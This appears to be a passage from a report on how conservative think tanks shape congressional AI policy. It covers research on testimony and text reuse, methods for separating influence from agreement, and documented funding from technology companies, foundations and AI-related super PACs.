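For *The Thinkers*, Fagan studied Heritage, AEI and two progressive think tanks, using about 30,000 of their reports and records of their lobbying, testimony and citations on the floor of Congress. He found that their testimony and polarization in Congress rose together from 1973 to 2017, with testimony rising one Congress earlier. He told Grossmann that the fit was almost too good, because taken literally it would mean that think tanks were the only cause of polarization, which he called "obviously not true".

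Fagan (2022), in *Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks*, reached a more careful conclusion from testimony, newspaper citations and think-tank revenue. He thought the relationship was real but that other forces probably worked through think tanks. Ideological donors, for example, could not write a welfare bill themselves, but they could pay for an organization that would.

Tevi Troy, a former White House aide, thinks Fagan leaves out part of the cause. In his review, *White Paper Trail*, Troy argues that many conservative scholars moved to think tanks because universities had become hostile to them. If so, conservative think tanks grew partly because political division had already reached the universities. Albert (2025), in *Partisan Policy Networks*, agrees with Fagan that many research organizations have turned from neutral sources into party allies, and argues that the policies they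 help produce are often poorly informed and out of line with public opinion.

Fagan's work on timing is more useful for judging influence. He expected think tanks to publish more about whatever Congress was taking up that year, but of the four he studied, only Heritage did. The others kept working on their own priorities and looked for a bill that might include them. Thierer's moratorium, which ended up in a budget bill, fits that pattern.

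Heritage has tried to get research to Congress before votes since its founding. Rich (2009) recounts in *Policy Influence* that in 1971 Paul Weyrich, a Senate aide, received a careful AEI analysis of the supersonic transport program days after the Senate had voted on it. Weyrich and Edwin Feulner helped found Heritage two years later so that research would arrive in time.

### Following the words into a bill

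Joshua Lerner has come closest to measuring what Congress takes from its witnesses. In one part of *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner 2017), later the article *Getting the message across* (2018), he estimated the ideology of more than 120 think tanks from their board members' campaign donations. Members of Congress cited more extreme think tanks more often in floor speeches, but committees called them to testify less often. Lerner's explanation is that members risk nothing by citing a think tank, while a witness has to look like an expert.

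Think tanks' connections mattered more than their ideology in getting invitations to testify. Ten additional employees with a background in the federal government or lobbying were associated with 70 to 200 more invitations, even after Lerner controlled for the think tank's budget. His data stop in 2005, but testimony about AI seems to fit the same pattern. Neil Chilson, David Feith and Matt Pottinger all had federal jobs before they testified about AI for think tanks.

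Lerner concedes that citations and testimony probably reflect positions members already held more than any influence on those positions. He therefore tried a more direct test on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. He used plagiarism software to compare testimony from 61 hearings with five versions of the bill, looking for matching strings of at least five words, then removed stock phrases by hand. The bill shared more language with testimony on complicated subjects, such as bank supervision, than on simple ones. Academics' words also appeared in the bill more often than other speakers', though that result was less consistent.

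His best example is a proposal Bill Foster made at a hearing that credit ratings should have three digits, one each for the chance of default in normal, severe and extreme conditions. A section of the bill contained the same scheme, including the 50 percent fall in asset prices that defined an extreme case. Two people are unlikely to have invented that separately. But Foster, a physicist, was a Democratic congressman and could have put the idea into the bill himself.

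The method also doesn't show who wrote the matching words first, so a match may mean that a witness quoted an early draft of the bill. Lerner's model doesn't separate think tanks from other witnesses, so it can't show whether Congress copies think tanks more or less than other witnesses.

Ideas are harder to trace when bills merge. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used text matching in *Tracing Policy Ideas* to show that the few bills that become law often include language from other bills. A researcher looking for American Compass's wording on chips in 2026 would have to follow it from the committee bills into the annual defense bill.

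*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared state bills from 1995 to 2013 with nearly 1,000 legislative proposals leaked from a business lobbying group. This gave it a big advantage over studies of Congress, because the researchers didn't have to guess what the group had asked for. Nothing similar has leaked from the think tanks that work on AI.

### What would separate influence from agreement

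Timing is the easiest test of a think tank's influence. A proposal that appears after a chair has taken a position can't have caused that position. Thierer's proposal for a moratorium passes this test. But a think tank that times its papers to coming votes, as Heritage does, will often publish just before Congress acts, whether or not anyone reads the paper. An idea that was circulating well before anyone expected a bill is better evidence of influence.

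Shared wording is evidence that a think tank influenced a bill only if the wording is unusual. "Patchwork" is too common to count. An odd definition or a distinctive number would be much stronger evidence, and a mistake would be the strongest, because shared conservative principles could not explain why a bill repeated an error that had appeared only in one think tank's paper.

A changed position is even more convincing if the member's earlier view is on record and nothing else explains the change. Tim Scott's support for the chip bills in December 2026 doesn't meet the second condition because it came right after the Nvidia scandal, which could explain it. Researchers also need a comparison group. If four of ten offices that attend a briefing then cosponsor a bill, and three of ten similar offices that stayed away do the same, the briefing may have added about one cosponsor. It may have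 added none, because offices that choose to attend were probably already leaning toward the bill.

Random assignment would solve that problem. R Street could, for example, offer an AI briefing to 200 Republican House offices and draw lots for 100 places. The two groups would differ only by chance before the briefing, so the briefing would have caused any clear difference afterward in cosponsorships or questions at hearings. Asking staff which think tanks matter, as Rich did in earlier research, is much easier, but it measures reputation rather than influence.

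Such an experiment is possible, and researchers have tried related ones on Congress. *More than Mere Access* (2022), by Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, was an experiment on moneyed interests and the information they provide. But if 20 percent of the offices without a briefing cosponsored the bill, the briefing would have to raise the rate to about 38 percent for a study of that size to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and few briefings are that persuasive. Aides also talk to one another, which would spread the argument to offices not chosen for a briefing.

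An even bigger difficulty is that the most influential people are too few for a randomized experiment. Energy and Commerce has one chair, Brett Guthrie, and a handful of senior counsels. An experiment could show that briefings persuade ordinary members without showing who persuaded Guthrie.

### What probably carries over to AI

None of these studies is about AI. The witness data end in 2018 and the citation data end in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In September 2021, the Abundance Institute didn't exist yet, and American Compass was a year old.

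The findings about chairs should hold anyway. Chairs control invitations on every subject, and they have the same reasons to pick sympathetic witnesses for AI as for health care. Lerner's finding on complexity may apply even more strongly. Few congressional aides are experts on frontier models, so a committee that needs to define one has to look elsewhere for the definition. A think tank may have more influence over such details than over whether to preempt state laws, because any Republican can form a view on preemption without technical help.

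It is less clear that think tanks will fill the gap. In a draft paper, Dye expects academics to make up a larger share of expert witnesses while an issue is new and a smaller share as it matures. If that is right, think tanks' share should grow as AI becomes a routine subject. The nine AI hearings with right-of-center witnesses can't be used to test this, because that sample would exclude any hearing where only professors testified.

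The research on parties applies less well to AI. It sorts think tanks into left, right and neutral, which would put R Street and American Compass in the same group. On AI, an observer would mostly want to know which right-leaning voices a Republican committee will listen to, for example whether Energy and Commerce will listen to Thierer or to the Institute for Family Studies. Knowing that Republican committees prefer right-leaning think tanks doesn't help predict that.

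Fagan also found that party-aligned think tanks wrote little about science and technology, where the parties were not very divided. Heritage and AEI now write about AI regularly, so that finding is out of date for this subject. If his broader pattern holds, the parties will grow further apart on AI as think tanks write more about it. So far AI has not split Congress neatly by party, as the 99–1 vote against the moratorium showed. Foreign policy is an exception to Fagan's pattern, and chip exports may become another. Think tanks write about foreign policy constantly, yet the parties remain less divided on it than on many other issues.

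AI also moves faster than this research can measure. Fagan's analysis tracks change from one two-year Congress to the next. A series like his would have a single data point for the Congress that began in January 2025, which would cover the moratorium's defeat, the Mythos announcement, the attack on Hugging Face and Trump's "hoax" posts.

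## Who pays, and what funding records can show

Critics often accuse free-market think tanks of repeating what technology companies pay them to say about AI, and accuse conservatives who want AI rules of fronting for left-wing foundations or effective altruists. A Republican aide can check only a little of this, because the law lets think tanks keep most donors' names private.

### What the public can see

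Most tax-exempt groups must file a yearly return with the IRS, the Form 990, which anyone can read. The public copy gives total contributions but leaves out donors' names, although the IRS receives the names of large donors. ProPublica's *Archbridge Institute*, a page in a free database of these returns, shows that one small think tank took in $3,666,966 in 2025, nearly all of it from contributions.

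Grants are easier to trace through the funder's tax returns than the recipient's. Private foundations have to list every grant they make, and trade associations and other nonprofits list most of theirs, so a researcher can search those returns for a think tank's name. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a grant-search company's profile built this way, lists $28.3 million in grants to R Street from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025. The method misses individual donors. It also misses companies that give directly, since corporate tax returns are confidential.

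Some donors give through an intermediary such as DonorsTrust, which collects money from wealthy conservatives and passes it to groups that favor free markets. The records then list DonorsTrust as the donor. According to DeSmog, a climate news site, the fund's yearly intake rose from $45.9 million in 2012 to $103.4 million in 2013.

Companies file lobbying reports every quarter that list the bills they worked on and how much they spent. Gifts to think tanks generally don't count as lobbying, so the reports don't show them.

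Google and Meta disclose a little more, though neither gives amounts. Google lists the groups that get "the most substantial contributions" from its US policy team, and Meta publishes what it calls a "representative list" of groups it works with. When the Guardian asked Google how much it had given to groups on its page, the company declined to answer, according to Mother Jones' *Google Has Made Some Generous Contributions to Climate Change Deniers* (2019).

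Think tanks could fill the gap themselves, and a few do. The Niskanen Center (2026), a moderate think tank, publishes a list of gifts of $10,000 or more, with the amounts, and updates it monthly, though donors can opt out. Brookings' *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) groups donors by size of gift, and Brookings doesn't let corporations give anonymously. The update shows that Google's charitable arm gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025. The R Street Institute posts its tax returns and takes no government money, but its finances page doesn't name donors.

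The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* recommends that Congress require policy nonprofits to name corporate and government donors that give more than $10,000. The requirement would not cover rich individuals. The paper also recommends fuller disclosure from witnesses. House witnesses already have to report federal grants and foreign-government payments related to their subject, but not corporate gifts.

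### The record for seven think tanks

| Think tank | On Google's 2025 list | On Meta's 2025 list | Other documented money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage | No | No | None for AI |
| AEI | Yes | Yes | None for AI |
| R Street | Yes | No | Hewlett Foundation, $7.1 million, 2020–2024; Charles Koch Institute, $935,000, 2020–2022 |
| Abundance Institute | Yes | Yes | None for AI |
| American Compass | Yes | No | Hewlett Foundation, $3.8 million, 2020–2024 |
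| AFPI | No | No | $10 million for AI over three years from November 2025, donors unnamed |
| Institute for Family Studies | No | No | Future of Life Institute, $550,000, 2025 |

A "no" in the table is weak evidence that a company gave nothing, because Google lists only its larger gifts and Meta lists only a sample. Searching Google's list for "Heritage" turns up the Wyoming Heritage Foundation, which is a different group from the Heritage Foundation. Where the table has a "yes," the amount could be a few thousand dollars or a few million.

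R Street has the fullest funding record, but little of it concerns AI. Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* lists $1.25 million in March 2024 for general operating support, and much of the other foundation money is for energy, elections and criminal justice. The closest thing to a technology grant is $800,000 from the Knight Foundation in 2024 for research on the quality of online information. The Consumer Technology Association gave $18,743 that year. Google's direct gift could be larger than that, but it would not appear in these records.

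The figures for American Compass come from a hostile source, the Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), which examined tax filings after Oren Cass criticized modern capitalism in *The New York Times*. It found that foundations it considers liberal supplied $5.4 million of the $9.5 million American Compass raised from 2020 to 2024, and that Hewlett pledged another $1.5 million in November 2025. An earlier news report, NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank*, counted at least $2.46 million from Hewlett and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Compass* describes the grants as general support for work on family, community and industry, and does not mention AI.

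The Institute for Family Studies received the only documented grant in the table from an AI-safety funder for work on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to its page *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The funder's *2025 Grants* page lists only "some" of that year's awards, so other think tanks could have received money too.

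The America First Policy Institute (2025) called its $10 million program the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy but did not say who funded it.

Heritage has no documented AI funding, but in March 2026 it joined the Institute for Family Studies and others in the Alliance for a Better Future. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising for AI and child-safety rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The article doesn't name the alliance's donors.

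### Do free-market groups speak for technology companies?

Google's list includes at least seven organizations whose people signed the January 2026 letter supporting preemption: R Street, the Abundance Institute, Americans for Tax Reform, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and three trade associations.

The head of Stop Child Predators also signed the letter. Issue One, which works on money in politics, reports that Meta supplied 99.9 percent of the roughly $125,000 that the Stop Child Predators Partnership raised in 2023 and 2024. NetChoice, another signer, supplied all $210,000 that the partnership's sister coalition raised in 2023. An aide who took the signature as an independent view from child-safety advocates would have wanted to know about this funding.

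The older accusation concerns groups funded by both Google and the Koch network. Tech Transparency Project's *Google and the Koch Network* counts at least 32 policy groups and universities that have taken money from both since 2010. In June 2020, after NBC reported that Google had pulled its ads from The Federalist, a conservative website, a Google employee emailed dozens of people at such groups to dispute the story. The recipients included the heads of R Street and Heritage Action, according to Mediaite's *Google Activated Koch Network to Defend it After Federalist Throwdown, Email Reveals*. Google could evidently reach these people quickly, but the email doesn't establish that any of them did anything for the company.

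DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) makes a different case about Americans for Prosperity, which wants fewer rules for AI and for the power plants that supply it. Koch, Inc. could profit from both because it sells fossil fuels and has started building data centers. Neither organization replied to DeSmog. Koch's financial interest is real, but the Koch network opposed regulation of many industries long before anyone built data centers for AI.

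In its 2025 impact report, the R Street Institute concedes that "no research organization is entirely free from outside influence" but says that its scholars, not its funders, set the research agenda. Years earlier, the head of an energy group accused it of working for climate donors. R Street replied more bluntly then, saying that its donors' identity mattered no more to the debate than the identity of his, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits. That is a fair answer to readers who can judge the argument themselves, but an aide with an hour to prepare for a markup often can't, so it helps the aide to know who funds the work.

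In the impact report, R Street also tells supporters that it originated the idea of an AI moratorium and testified about it four times in 2025. Thierer's 2024 paper supports the first claim, though a group has good reason to describe its influence generously to its funders.

### Do conservatives who want AI rules take the left's money?

Two of the think tanks in the table took the kind of money the accusers mean. American Compass received grants from left-of-center foundations, and the Institute for Family Studies from an AI-safety funder. But the best-known articles on such funding are mostly about other organizations.

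The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) is about Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups that lobbied for AI safety bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican, days before he introduced a bill that the White House later called "unfixable".

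The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that Encode's 2024 funding included $125,000 from an Omidyar group and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, which two Democratic donors run. By Grantable's count, Heising-Simons also gave $1.35 million between 2020 and 2024 to R Street, which is on the other side of the AI debate from Encode. If a Heising-Simons grant makes a group's advice on AI suspect, that concern applies more strongly to R Street than to Encode.

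Encode told the Examiner that it is nonpartisan and had worked with Ted Cruz and the Trump administration to pass a law against sexual deepfakes. The Secure AI Project said that voters in both parties overwhelmingly support such bills. It does not disclose its donors, and its chief executive used to work for the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The Examiner returned to the subject in May with *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), about Humans First, the group behind the letter from more than 60 Trump allies. Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Moskovitz's philanthropy. Its leader, the Trump ally Amy Kremer, said that she didn't know who Moskovitz was, that he had given the center nothing for several years, and that Humans First was separate by the time she arrived.

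Some of the spending totals in circulation are nearly useless. The Bull Moose Project, a populist group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that figure includes left-of-center politics and general grantmaking. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks cited $1 billion and argued that the money had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration's critics respond that attacks on effective altruism distract from a public worry that is growing anyway.

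American Compass and its donors don't deny the connection. Chris Griswold, its policy director, told NOTUS that he cares less about party than about whether people see that markets need limits. Jennifer Harris of Hewlett said it was important to fund groups "across the ideological spectrum". The Cato Institute, which is on both Google's list and Meta's, has called American Compass "right-wing progressives".

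Both of the Examiner's articles on the states quote a sensible test that Mike Watson of the conservative Capital Research Center proposed in 2021. He saw nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money, but he would be skeptical if "nominal conservatives start rushing to the left" as the money arrives. This test is hard to apply to American Compass because Hewlett has supported it since it opened in 2020, so there is no earlier position to compare.

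### Campaign money aimed at Republicans

Campaign groups have much more money than most of these think tanks and follow different rules. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but it has to name its donors. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), can lobby freely and do some campaigning without naming its donors. An ordinary think tank can't campaign for candidates.

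Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants light regulation and an end to the patchwork of state laws. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the PAC ended June with $31.5 million after giving $10 million to each of two affiliated PACs. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, runs ads promoting a national AI framework rather than candidates.

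(Building America's Future is a separate pro-Trump nonprofit that Elon Musk helps fund. It ran a six-figure ad campaign for preemption in late 2025, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.)

Public First Action, on the other side, is an advocacy nonprofit that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helps lead. It has three linked PACs, one of them for Republicans. By the end of June it said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

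On July 17 it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. The project opened with more than $7 million in ads featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Leading the Future had already committed $5 million to Donalds's run for governor of Florida. Both sides are supporting Donalds, so it is hard to tell which view of AI either is rewarding.

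Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million four days after the Republican project began. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can go toward influencing an election. That limit probably matters less than it sounds, because money for public education frees other money for campaigning. Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies, but Citation Needed, a site that tracks this spending, points out that the group's other donors are not public. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors either.

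By the end of June the two networks had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First Action's Republican project alone was to cost more than American Compass raised in its first five years.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) accuses a few technology billionaires of using this money to force preemption through. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) quotes a statement from Leading the Future's organizers that a national framework would create jobs and protect families. Thierer of R Street makes a similar argument about national rules, but members of Congress have different reasons to listen to each group. R Street can offer them a memo or a witness, while a super PAC like Leading the Future can pay for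 ads against them in a primary.

### Does the money explain the positions?

The table fits the first accusation fairly well. R Street, AEI and the Abundance Institute have all received technology money, and their AI writers mostly want light regulation. Heritage, AFPI and the Institute for Family Studies are on neither company's list, and all three have published calls for tougher rules. But companies would also choose to support people who already agreed with them, which would produce the same pattern.

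Hewlett has given generously to both R Street and American Compass, which disagree about industrial policy and chip exports. Google's list of recipients includes American Compass and the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium. Google may be paying for access to everyone or maintaining relationships, but either way, its gifts are a poor guide to what recipients will write.

The Foundation for American Innovation is the clearest case of a group going against its donors. Its supporters include the Koch network's Stand Together Trust, according to DeSmog, and it is on both companies' lists. It has still campaigned for tighter chip controls, while Americans for Prosperity, part of the same network, fought the GAIN AI Act. AEI's opposition to chip sales is weaker evidence of independence from donors, because Google and Meta don't need Nvidia to sell chips to China, and Meta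 may find chips easier to buy if Chinese companies can't buy them.

R Street's rejection of the rumored bargain over online safety bills in June 2026 also doesn't establish its independence. Technology companies were reportedly ready to accept the bargain, but they want different things. Meta says it favors making app stores check users' ages and get parents' approval, as one of the bills would require. Google runs an app store and would have to do the checking. R Street, which is on Google's list but not Meta's, opposed that bill. It had the same constitutional objection to the Kids Online Safety Act, which could explain its position without Google's money, but the funding records don't rule out that the money had an influence.

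Timing can sometimes help show whether a funder shaped a position. Thierer was defending permissionless innovation years before he joined R Street, so R Street's donors didn't give him the idea. However, he did much of that earlier work at the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from a Charles Koch foundation. The public record gives the year of the Institute for Family Studies' grant but not the month, so it doesn't show whether the grant came before the institute began polling against the moratorium, which it was doing by June 2025. The institute's polls and Nathan Hayden's memo are about children and the powers of the states, while its funder worries most about loss of control.

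Funding probably affects how much a group publishes more than what it believes. AFPI announced its $10 million in November 2025. Yusuf Mahmood testified for the group five months later, and Joel Thayer's position paper followed in August. Both men may have held their views for years, but research staff need salaries. The offices that read their work cannot find out who is paying for the program.
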